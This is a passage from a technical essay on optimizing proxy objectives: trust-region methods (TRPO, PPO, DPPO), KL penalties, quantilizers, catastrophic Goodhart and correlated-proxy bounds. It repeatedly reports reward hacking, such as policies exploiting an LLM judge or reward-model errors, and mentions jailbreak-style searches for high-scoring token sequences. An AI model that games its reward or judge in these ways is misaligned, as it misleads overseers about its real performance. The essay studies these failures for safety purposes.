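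Another answer is that the true objective may be too hard to measure at every step. A platform could survey its users' well-being twice a year but not after every recommendation. The aircraft designers optimized a fast simulation between runs of a slow one, which saved them most of the computing time. Neth suggests comparing the burden of using the true objective with the loss from optimizing the proxy. For the platform that loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86 points, so finding and maximizing U is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is equivalent to less than 5.86 points.

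The local result also requires less than Proposition 5. The robot doesn't have to hold anything constant, and the proof uses only the behaviour of U and C near the current state, so the objections to compactness do not affect it. The human needs a correct ranking of which attributes belong in the proxy, but not exact sensitivities. Mistakes between closely ranked attributes reduce U only slightly. For example, if the robot wrongly moves one unit of resource from diversity to well-being at the start, U falls by less than 0.01.

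However, large mistakes are likely when an attribute isn't measured. Suppose that the platform has followed the path in the table until well-being is down to 2. Well-being now has the highest sensitivity of the four attributes, but the three that the designers can measure look healthy, with revenue at 6.63, engagement quality at 4 and diversity at 6. Without a measurement of well-being, the designers have no reason to change the proxy, and every further step along this path lowers U. Even a large survey budget would not help with an attribute that nobody has thought of, such as Russell's colour of the sky. Neth's objection is strongest in these cases, which are also the reason omitted terms are worrying.

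Even a proxy that includes every attribute can still fail. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with everything people care about but trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. If at least one Pareto optimum has a value to people at or below some low level, then enough optimization of some proxy of this kind brings the world's value to people down to that level or lower. In the paper's example, an AI system runs a restaurant with an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it ends up sacrificing satisfaction completely.

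On the recommendation platform, a proxy that counts all four attributes but gives revenue a hundred times the weight of each other attribute leads to revenue of almost 10 and 0.1 of each other attribute. U is then about 10.3, well below the 14.14 that results from leaving two attributes out. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. But a human who updates a proxy has to get the rates right as well as the list of attributes, and sensitivity measures those rates.

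Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should treat the design of objectives as ongoing and adjust incentives as the state of the world and the robot's behaviour change. Their theorems support this by showing that, in the same model, a fixed proxy can do unlimited harm but a well-chosen sequence of proxies cannot. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* reaches a similar position using different mathematics. Its catastrophe results cover only objectives that a designer fixes in advance, and it predicts that an agent will do better if people can correct it as they watch it act, or if it can ask them about outcomes it is unsure of. But it does not prove this or establish when such updating would avert a catastrophe.

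Neth agrees that changing the proxy can sometimes prevent failure. His own proposal, to stop when things get worse, requires less information but guarantees less. There is a good case for frequent updates if a platform can compare its attributes at least roughly and its optimizer wastes little, but the updates must also take effect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to change its objective, and a proxy built from the most sensitive attributes gives the robot no reason to cooperate.

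## Policy updates limited by KL divergence

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee requires a robot that moves slowly between updates. Some reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a policy by rewarding its actions, also limit how far each update can move the policy. These algorithms have their own improvement theorem, but it addresses a problem other than incomplete objectives.

### Why policy improvement needs short steps

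Suppose a delivery robot makes two choices on every trip. It can cross a wet floor instead of going around it, and it can drive fast along the last corridor. Doing either one alone saves a minute, but wet wheels skid at high speed, so doing both loses ten minutes.

The old policy makes neither change. An algorithm that evaluates each change in the situations the old policy visits estimates that each saves a minute, and predicts that making both will save two. Each estimate is correct if the robot otherwise behaves as before. The prediction for both is wrong because the robot then reaches the corridor with wet wheels, which it never did under the old policy.

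If the new policy makes each change with probability α, it saves a minute when it makes exactly one of them and loses ten when it makes both:

predicted gain = 2α

actual gain = 2α(1 − α) − 10α² = 2α − 12α²

At α = 0.5, the algorithm predicts a gain of 1 minute, but the robot loses 2 minutes. At α = 0.1, the predicted gain is 0.2 minutes and the actual gain is 0.08. At α = 0.01, the predicted gain is 0.02 minutes and the actual gain is 0.0188. The error shrinks with the square of α because a skid requires two changes on the same trip.

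The general version uses four quantities:

- η(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π. A reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount factor γ is below 1.
- ρ(s) is how often a policy visits state s, with later visits discounted in the same way.
- π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s.
- A(s, a), the advantage, is how much better it is to take action a once in state s and then follow the old policy than to follow the old policy throughout.

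The exact return of a new policy is

η(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ_new(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A(s, a)

Nobody knows ρ_new before running the new policy, so the algorithm uses the old policy's visits instead. This gives the surrogate objective:

L(new) = η(old) + Σₛ ρ_old(s) Σₐ π_new(a|s) A(s, a)

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, studied new policies that follow the old policy with probability 1 − α and an alternative with probability α. The gain is the sum of a term proportional to α times the alternative's average advantage over the states the old policy visits, and a remainder of order α². If that average is positive, a small enough α improves the policy, but switching completely (α = 1) can make it much worse. They also proved a lower bound on the gain for every α and reported that it is exact in a two-state example, so it can't be tightened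 without further assumptions.

### The TRPO bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the result from mixtures to any new policy. They measure the change in behaviour by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. Moving from 50% and 50% to 60% and 40%, for example, is a total variation of 0.1. Their bound is

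η(new) ≥ L(new) − [4γA_max / (1 − γ)²]·α²

Here α is the largest total variation in any state, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. The squared total variation never exceeds the KL divergence, so the bound still holds with the largest KL divergence in place of α². An algorithm that maximizes the right-hand side at every update never lowers η.

The bound guarantees improvement only for tiny steps. With γ = 0.99, it subtracts 39,600·A_max·α². Shifting a fraction α of the probability can raise the average advantage in a state by at most 2α·A_max, and the discounted state visits add up to 100, so L can rise by at most 200·A_max·α. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below 200/39,600, or about 0.005. A policy that chooses evenly between two actions could raise the probability of one from 50% to about 50.5%.

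Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theory leads to very small steps. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, instead maximizes L while keeping the average KL divergence below a fixed limit, which is 0.01 nats in their simulated robot experiments. This limit lets the probability of one option in an even two-way choice rise from 50% to about 57%. The theorem doesn't cover steps this large, but TRPO worked well in the experiments, learning to swim, hop and walk. A similar method with a fixed step-size parameter could not produce hopping or walking gaits that moved forward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) gave the average-KL limit some theoretical support by proving that it bounds the worst-case loss of reward.

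### What is local in this guarantee

The surrogate objective L has the same value and slope as the expected return η at the old policy because the algorithm calculates both from the same rewards. This gives the first-order agreement that classical trust-region methods need. Away from the old policy, L is only approximate because it assumes that the new policy visits states as often as the old one does. The policy improvement theorem takes the reward as given.

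If the reward is a proxy P, then η is the expected total of P, and the theorem guarantees an improvement in P. The guarantee doesn't extend to a term W that P omits, because the advantages in L don't include W.

Suppose the delivery robot's reward counts only minutes, but people have to jump aside when it speeds down the corridor, and its owner would accept a three-minute delay to avoid that. The true change is then

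change in U = 2α − 12α² − 3α = −α − 12α²

At α = 0.01, the proxy rises by 0.0188 minutes and U falls by the equivalent of 0.0112 minutes. The proxy improves for any α between 0 and 1/6, but U falls for every α above 0, so shorter steps don't help, as in the nail factory. A ratio test that measures only P doesn't help either.

The owner could apply the theorem to U by adding a penalty for startling people to the reward, but then the proxy would no longer omit that term. Of the three claims about small steps, the TRPO bound supports claim B with P in place of U. It does not cover claim A, that omitted terms barely change.

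A better trust region can speed up the optimization of a flawed proxy. In *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two language models against a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. With their improved limit on policy updates, the learned reward rose substantially faster and further than with a standard method. The learned reward could have risen in the same way without the responses getting better. There is no sign that this happened, since the resulting model also did very well on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated comparison of responses.

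### Clipping in PPO

TRPO requires expensive calculations at each update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its explicit limit with a cheaper rule called clipping. For each action in the data, PPO divides the new probability by the old one to get a ratio r, and maximizes the average of

min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

PPO's clip function replaces any ratio of new to old action probability outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range, and ε is typically 0.2. If an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.30, raising the probability above 0.36 does not increase the objective further. If the advantage is negative, the same is true of lowering the probability below 0.24. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so PPO can still correct a change in the wrong direction,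 however large.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO scored 0.82 with clipping, at best 0.74 with an adaptive KL penalty, and −0.39 with no limit on the updates. The weight of the KL penalty doubles when an update moves the policy much further than a target distance and halves when it moves the policy much less. Classical trust-region methods adjust their radius in a similar way, but they use a ratio test rather than the distance moved.

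Later studies found that clipping does not enforce a true trust region. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that all ratios equal 1 at the start of an update, so clipping has no effect on the first step. If the objective is steep, that step can take the policy far outside the intended range. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, observed ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. Clipping stops an action's own term in the objective from pushing its ratio further out, but the policy's parameters affect many actions, so updates meant for other actions can still do so.

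Wang and colleagues also proved that the KL divergence can be infinite even when the ratio for the sampled action stays in range. Suppose the probabilities of three actions change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If the data contain only the first action, its ratio is exactly 1, but the KL divergence is infinite because the third action's probability has fallen to 0. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) shows that total variation, by contrast, stays bounded if all the ratios do, though clipping doesn't ensure that they do.

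In practice, policies often stayed close to their predecessors. Engstrom and colleagues found that well-tuned PPO kept the average KL divergence small even while it broke the ratio limit. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) found the same on eight simulated tasks without clipping, as long as the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) was small. The score of −0.39 without clipping therefore seems to depend on the other training settings. Engstrom and colleagues also attribute most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to details of the code, such as how it scales rewards, rather than to clipping.

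### Clipping in language models

Clipping is less suited to language models because they choose each token, or piece of text, from a huge vocabulary. The total variation between two policies is half the average of |r − 1| over all the tokens the old policy might produce. PPO uses only the sampled token, so it limits what Qi and colleagues call a noisy single-sample estimate. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same criticism.

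In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, so PPO clips the update, although only about 1% of the probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip the update, although 19% of the probability has moved. Their method, DPPO, limits updates using the change in probability instead of the ratio.

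They also derive an improvement bound for language models, with a penalty that grows with T(T − 1), where T is the response length in tokens. For a 1,000-token response, the penalty is about two million times the product of the largest possible reward and the squared total variation. A second version of the bound grows more slowly with length, but both take the reward as given.

Limits on updates still help keep training stable. Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 maths problems that it could already solve some of the time, so a stable method should have approached 100% accuracy. Methods without a trust region collapsed despite very low learning rates, while DPPO, which uses one, reached almost full reward. The main cause of the collapses was a small share of updates, at most 0.5%, that made a previously likely token much less likely.

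Part of the difficulty was that the generation and training software calculate slightly different probabilities from the same parameters. DPPO worked when it measured distance from the policy that generated the responses, and failed when it used probabilities recalculated by the training software. A trust region has to be centred on the policy that produced the data, because the surrogate objective relies on the states that policy visited.

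*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that blocking an update to one token leaves the two policies as far apart as before. The policy is still outside the trust region, so the condition for guaranteed improvement still fails. The paper recommends excluding the whole response from the update. The same objection applies to DPPO, which also blocks updates to individual tokens.

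### A moving centre and a fixed one

TRPO and PPO limit the distance between one policy and the next. After each iteration, the limit is measured from the new policy. Developers of language models often add a separate penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The two are easy to confuse because both use KL divergence and discourage large changes, but only the penalty accounts for the total distance from the start.

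Suppose a robot draws its speed from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and training changes only the mean. The KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared difference between their means. With a limit of 0.01 nats per update, the mean can move by at most 0.141 each time. If every update moves it that far, the divergence from the starting policy after n updates is

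- 0.01·n nats on average, if each update goes up or down at random
- 0.01·n² nats, if all the updates go in the same direction

| Updates | Largest divergence in one update | From the start, random directions (average) | From the start, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 |

Both totals grow without bound. Optimizing a fixed proxy usually gives a total closer to the last column, since the proxy tends to reward the same changes repeatedly. A stricter limit per update only delays the movement. At 0.0001 nats per update, the policy takes 1,000 updates instead of 100 to reach 100 nats.

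An example from Kakade and Langford shows that even infinitely small steps can greatly change how often a policy visits each state. In a world with two states, the policy first learns to stay longer in one, and the share of time it spends in the other falls from 20% to about one in ten million. The policy then has almost no data from that other state, so its progress stalls for a very long time. The reward in this example is complete, so the problem does not come from using a proxy.

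With a fixed reference policy, training maximizes the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from that policy, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the robot's reward rises by 1 for each unit of speed and β is 0.5, the mean settles 2 units from its starting point, at a divergence of 2 nats, and further updates do not move it.

The penalty limits the distance only indirectly, because a larger reward can outweigh it. If the reward rises twice as fast, the mean settles 4 units away, at 8 nats. When all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can be at most 1/β nats from the reference, since beyond that the penalty would exceed any possible gain in reward. This limit is 10 nats for a β of 0.1 but 1,000 nats for a β of 0.001, which may hardly restrict the policy.

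### What recent training recipes do

Recipes for training reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, differ on whether to keep the KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) uses a per-token KL penalty in its PPO experiments to keep the text fluent and coherent. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also keeps the penalty, partly to stop the policy from exploiting false signals in the reward. It reports that other recent work has dropped the penalty because models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to reason. It argues that this reason applies mostly to models that have not been fine-tuned on example answers.

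Dropping the KL penalty may make little difference to scores on the trained task. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters using GRPO. Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose from 41.5% to 53.4% with the penalty and to 54.0% without it. The paper infers that the model stayed fairly close to its starting point without the penalty. Accuracy is weak evidence for that, since two policies can score equally well and behave very differently in other respects.

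*APO* (2025) tested models that handle both images and text on general benchmarks as well as the trained reasoning tasks. Without the KL penalty, a model learned the reasoning tasks faster and did better on them, but it did consistently worse on the general benchmarks than a model trained with the penalty. The proxy objective omits general ability in this case, and the penalty partly protected it by limiting divergence from a fixed reference.

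Other recipes move the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* found that the penalty increasingly dominates as the policy moves away from the reference, until updates become very small, so it periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at regular intervals and compares the result to a trust region. The comparison is fair, but replacing the reference means the penalty no longer limits the total distance. The robot with a β of 0.5 would move another 2 units after every replacement. After nine replacements it could be 20 units from its original mean, a divergence of 200 nats.

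The penalty can also fail with a fixed reference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on tasks without checkable answers, using another language model as the judge. Models trained with the standard recipe, which had no KL penalty, learned to exploit the judge, according to a stronger judge's scores. Adding a penalty led to similar exploitation at every weight tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. The experiment covers one judge and one starting model, and a stronger penalty might have worked better, though it would also have left the model less room to learn.

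## What a limit on total distance guarantees for omitted terms

A KL penalty doesn't always keep a policy near its starting point. When it does, and the total divergence from the base policy stays below a known number, someone who can study the base policy's behaviour can calculate part of what will happen to an omitted term W.

### How the omitted term starts to move

One way to optimize a proxy is to keep every kind of output that the base policy produces and change only how often each one appears. If p₀(x) is the base probability of output x and P(x) is its proxy score, the new policy is

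p(x) = p₀(x)·exp(λP(x)) / Z

where λ sets the strength of the optimization and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the policies with the same average proxy score, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base policy. It is also the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β, with λ = 1/β.

As λ increases, the probability of each output changes at the rate p(x)·(P(x) − average P), so outputs with above-average scores become more common and the rest become rarer. Multiplying this rate by W(x) and adding up over all outputs gives

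rate of change in average W = average of W·(P − average P) = Cov(W, P)

At λ = 0 these averages are over the base policy's outputs, so the omitted term initially changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy over those outputs. It rises if outputs with high proxy scores tend to have high W, and falls if they tend to have low W.

The same formula with P in place of W shows that the average proxy score rises at a rate equal to its variance. For each point the proxy gains, W changes by Cov(W, P)/Var(P), and the true objective U rises only if Var(P) + Cov(W, P) is positive. Neither expression contains λ, so optimizing P less strongly doesn't improve the change in W per point of P.

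The researcher writes one full paper from a project half the time and splits the material into two thin papers otherwise, and P is the number of papers. If W is 2 for a full paper and 0 for a thin pair, the variance of P is 0.25 and its covariance with W is −0.5, so W falls by 2 for each increase of 1 in P. Splitting 60% of the time instead of 50% raises the average P by 0.1 papers per project and lowers the average W by 0.2.

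For small changes, the KL divergence is about λ²·Var(P)/2. The change in W is then about

ρ·σ_W·√(2·KL)

where ρ is the correlation between W and P and σ_W is the standard deviation of W, both under the base policy. The researcher has a ρ of −1, a σ_W of 1 and a divergence of 0.020 nats, which gives the same loss of 0.2. Because of the square root, a limit a hundred times stricter reduces the loss only tenfold.

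The covariance can change as the policy moves. In the earlier case where the researcher starts out equally likely to choose full papers, thin pairs or unpublished projects, the covariance is exactly zero at first, because full papers are in the middle of the proxy's scale. But as unpublished projects become rare, full papers become the lowest-scoring output that is still common, and further optimization removes them. The average of W falls from 0.67 at the start to 0.49 at λ = 1 and 0.23 at λ = 2. A developer who correctly measured the covariance on samples from the base policy would have had no warning of this fall.

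### A bound for any policy within the limit

Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, covers every policy within a given divergence, however the optimizer found it. It states that the total variation between two policies is at most √(KL/2). If the omitted term ranges over B, from its lowest possible value to its highest, then shifting a share of the probability can change its average by at most that share of B. So

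change in average W ≤ B·√(KL/2)

At 0.02 nats the bound is 0.1B. In the researcher's case, W has a range of 2, so the bound is 0.2, and W changes by very nearly that much. At 0.5 nats the bound is half the range. From 2 nats it is at least the whole range, so it adds no information.

For a language model, the relevant divergence is that of the whole response, which is the sum of the divergences at each token. At 0.002 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 2 nats. The bound is then uninformative, even though the probabilities at each token have barely changed.

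Below 2 nats, the inequality supports claim C, that harm stays under a bound known in advance, provided B is known. It also supports claim A in absolute terms, since a small enough divergence barely changes any omitted term with a limited range. It doesn't support claim B, that U rises. The same square-root bound also limits the proxy's gain, so the possible loss doesn't shrink faster than the gain.

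### Rare harms

A loss of a few percent of the range may be tolerable if the omitted term is something like the average quality of a response, but it would not be if the term concerns an irreversible action that the base policy takes once in a million times.

Let q be the base probability of such an action and a its new probability, and suppose that the policy otherwise behaves as before. The divergence is

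KL = a·ln(a/q) + (1 − a)·ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

If q is one in a million, a limit of 0.1 nats allows a to rise to about 1.2%, which is 12,000 times the base probability. The divergence stays within the limit because it multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, only about 9.4, by the new probability, which is still small.

| Limit on KL (nats) | Largest change in average W, as a share of its range | Largest probability of a one-in-a-million action |
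|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 22% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 100% | 18% |

The limit would have to be about 0.0000004 nats to ensure that the action no more than doubles in frequency. By Pinsker's inequality, no probability could then change by more than 0.04 percentage points, so the policy could hardly learn anything.

An optimizer is unlikely to reach these worst cases unless the proxy rewards the harmful action heavily. Suppose that proxy scores follow a normal distribution and that the optimizer reweights outputs by score up to 0.1 nats. An action that scores 10 standard deviations above the average then becomes about 80 times as common, far short of 12,000. This is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on an assumption about the proxy's scores, and the limit alone does not guarantee it.

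### Quantilizers

A cap on the probability ratio itself protects much better against rare harms. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an optimizer with such a cap, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash.

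A quantilizer ranks everything the base policy might do by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and samples from it in the same proportions as the base policy. With q = 0.1, the actions it keeps become ten times as likely as before, and the probability of the rest drops to zero. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/q times what it was under the base policy.

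The probability of the one-in-a-million action can then rise to at most one in 100,000. The KL divergence of this quantilizer from the base policy is ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A KL limit of the same size would let the action's probability reach about 20%, and Pinsker's inequality would rule out nothing. The guarantee also doesn't require knowing what the harm is, so it is one of the few results that would cover an omitted term like Russell's colour of the sky.

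According to *When to use quantilization*, Taylor also proved that if no action may become more than 1/q times as likely, no policy achieves a higher average proxy score than quantilizing.

The protection depends on how safe the base policy is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing with picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one, and then asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. If 1% of the base policy's actions are harmful and those actions also score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does harm every time. The factor of 1/q also compounds when the system quantilizes each choice separately. If a disaster requires three unusual choices in a row and q = 0.1 for each, the disaster can become a thousand times as likely. Quantilizing over whole plans keeps the factor at ten, but it requires a base policy for whole plans.

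*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that limiting the amount of optimization is worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution. Some arithmetic supports this doubt. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean and the top hundredth about 2.7. Moving from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the permitted harm tenfold but raises the average score by less than one standard deviation. That gain may be plenty if the base policy already produces a good answer one time in a hundred, but it is of little use if the base policy almost never does.

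### Errors with heavy tails

Rare outputs can also dominate the average proxy score if their scores are extreme enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies proxies that equal the true objective plus an error, so the omitted term is minus the error. The paper's results depend on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

A quantity has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a high threshold falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose that scores exceed t with probability 1/t³, so that doubling the threshold makes an excess only eight times rarer. An optimizer can then raise the probability of scores above t to 1/t^0.8, which is still small, and leave the rest of its behaviour in the old proportions:

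| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding it | New probability | Gain in average proxy score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 2.5% | 3.7 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | one in a trillion | 0.06% | 9.5 | 0.012 |
| 1,000,000 | one in 10¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 |

Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed distribution of scores, the gain can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero. They also prove that a language model can do this by changing how often it produces each response.

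The true objective, U, gains nothing from the unlimited proxy score. If U has a light tail, its average must approach the base policy's average as the divergence approaches zero, because almost all of the behaviour is unchanged. An unlimited proxy score with no more utility than before is called "catastrophic Goodhart". This result is disappointing for someone who wants small steps to be safe, but it becomes alarming if U itself has a heavy tail. An earlier version of the work, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that nothing is then certain about the average of U, which could even fall without limit.

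By the same theorem, a KL limit also restricts how much the average of any light-tailed omitted term can change, and the largest possible change approaches zero as the limit does. If the omitted term W follows a normal distribution, its average can change by at most σ_W·√(2·KL), which is 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats and 2 standard deviations at 2 nats. Unlike Pinsker's bound, this doesn't require W to have a finite range.

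### When the errors have light tails

A light-tailed error that is independent of U is much less harmful. If U and the error are both normally distributed with the same spread, reweighting by proxy score raises their averages by the same amount. Half of every gain in the proxy is then a gain in U, however far the optimization goes. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that, if U has no upper limit, its average grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens.

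They don't expect independence to hold in practice, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. In one of their examples, U follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right when U is above 1 or below −1. Otherwise, it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of U. But a score of 10 requires either a U of 10 or an error of at least 9 on an output with a U between −1 and 1. Such an error happens a few times in a million, and a U of 10 is far rarer, so almost every output with an extreme score has a U of at most 1.

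A hard cap on the divergence may not help much when the error has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues imagine an AI system that can adjust the quality of its normal responses, how often it exploits the error, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the divergence, so to stay under a cap the system has to exploit the error less often or lower the quality of its normal responses. Once exploits provide most of the reward, that quality matters less to the total, so the average of U would probably stay near its base level. They sketch this argument without proving it, and they also say that the outcome of a KL penalty depends on the details of training.

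Developers can avoid heavy tails by limiting the reward to a fixed interval, but this can distort the objective. A trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the cap, even though very large gains and losses matter a great deal to its owner.

### Measurements on reward models

To see which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts from Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

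Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences with very high scores, using an existing method for jailbreaking language models. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model had only about an e^−1340 probability of producing it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would be about 13 nats from the base policy and gain only about 0.02 in average reward.

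So a KL limit protects against gibberish that the base policy essentially never produces. It protects much less against an action with a one-in-a-million probability, because raising that probability to 1% takes less than 0.1 nats. Omitted harms that the base policy already commits occasionally are therefore the more serious concern.

The evidence that today's reward models have light tails is suggestive at best. It covers only two models, the search could reach only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward makes a light-tailed error likely but not certain. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked. They also suspect that the errors depend on U, since reward models fail under optimization despite their light tails.

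### Correlated proxies

The covariance result suggests a definition of a good proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is greater than zero, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. One example is average vehicle speed as a proxy for short commutes. The two are correlated under ordinary human driving, but a system that maximizes average speed blocks the highway's on-ramp by stopping a car there, so that traffic on the highway never has to slow down and the cars on the ramp wait forever.

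They define reward hacking as ending up with less true reward than the base policy. Under this definition, a policy whose true reward rises and then falls only partway back has not hacked the proxy.

Their theorem measures distance by the χ² divergence (chi-squared) between occupancy measures. If μ₀ is the occupancy measure of the base policy and μ that of the new one,

χ² = Σ (μ − μ₀)² / μ₀

where the sum runs over all states and actions. For the researcher who moves from 50% to 60%, this is 0.01/0.5 twice, or 0.04, about double the KL divergence. For rare actions the two differ enormously. Raising a one-in-a-million action to 1.2% costs 0.1 nats of KL, but its χ² divergence is about 140. A χ² limit of 0.2, which allows about as much ordinary change as 0.1 nats, would let that action reach only 0.045%. That is still 450 times the base probability, so a quantilizer remains the safer choice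 for harms of this kind.

The proof takes only a few lines. Rescale the proxy and the true reward so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and call them p and u. Their correlation is r, so the difference p − r·u has a mean of 0 and a variance of

1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r²

Under the new policy, the mean of this difference is Σ (μ − μ₀)(p − r·u). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, such a sum can't exceed the standard deviation under the base policy times √χ²:

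gain in p − r·(gain in u) ≤ √(1 − r²)·√χ²

Rearranging gives Laidlaw and colleagues' result:

gain in u ≥ (1/r)·[gain in p − √(1 − r²)·√χ²]

It holds for any policy that avoids states and actions the base policy never reaches.

### Why shorter steps don't satisfy the condition

At a correlation of 0.6, √(1 − r²) is 0.8, so the theorem guarantees an improvement in true reward only if the proxy gains more than 0.8·√χ² standard deviations. The proxy can gain at most √χ² standard deviations, again by Cauchy–Schwarz, so the guarantee requires the policy to achieve over 80% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance.

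If √χ² is 0.2, the threshold is 0.16. A proxy gain of 0.2 then guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.067 standard deviations, while a proxy gain of 0.1 guarantees only that it falls by no more than 0.1. Halving the change in the occupancy measure while keeping its direction reduces the proxy gain from 0.1 to 0.05 and the threshold to 0.08, so the gain is still below the threshold. The true reward can now fall by at most 0.05, so the shorter step helps with claim C but not with claim B.

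The ratio of the proxy's gain to √χ² depends only on the step's direction. It is the cosine of the angle between the step and the proxy's steepest direction. The correlation r is the cosine of the angle φ between the two rewards, so the threshold √(1 − r²) equals sin φ. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule uses the same number, although it measures distance differently.

Reweighting outputs by proxy score easily passes the test when the steps are short, because the ratio approaches 1. But if much of the variation in the proxy comes from situations the agent doesn't choose, such as which patient it has to treat, the agent can exploit only the remaining variation, and the ratio stays lower. For every r below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy passes the test. For every r, they also construct environments in which the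 policy that maximizes the guaranteed gain is the best one for the true reward.

### What the correlation leaves out

People can estimate r from the base policy's ordinary behaviour, which is an advantage over the angle in earlier methods. If a learned reward has an average squared error of at most 40% of the true reward's variance on that behaviour, r is at least 0.6. The divergence penalty makes up for the lack of data elsewhere because it rises steeply for states the base policy seldom visits.

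The estimate of r can still miss rare harms. Suppose that in ordinary behaviour the true reward has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6 with the proxy. Suppose also that a one-in-a-million accident, unrelated to the proxy under the base policy, lowers the true reward by 10,000 points. The accident adds 100 to the variance and reduces the true correlation to about 0.06. Someone who measured the true reward for 10,000 sampled actions would have a 99% chance of seeing no accident, in which case they would report about 0.6 and apply a correct theorem with the wrong r.

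The theorem also concerns the true reward as a whole, so an omitted term W may fall while the total rises. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the average of W can change by at most σ_W·√χ². Like Pinsker's bound, this bound shrinks as the distance shrinks, but it requires the standard deviation of W, σ_W, instead of its range.

### Five experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their method in five settings where plain optimization of the proxy fails:

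- In traffic control, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is a short commute.
- In pandemic policy, the system sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political cost of its decisions.
- In glucose control, the system gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients. The true reward measures their health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
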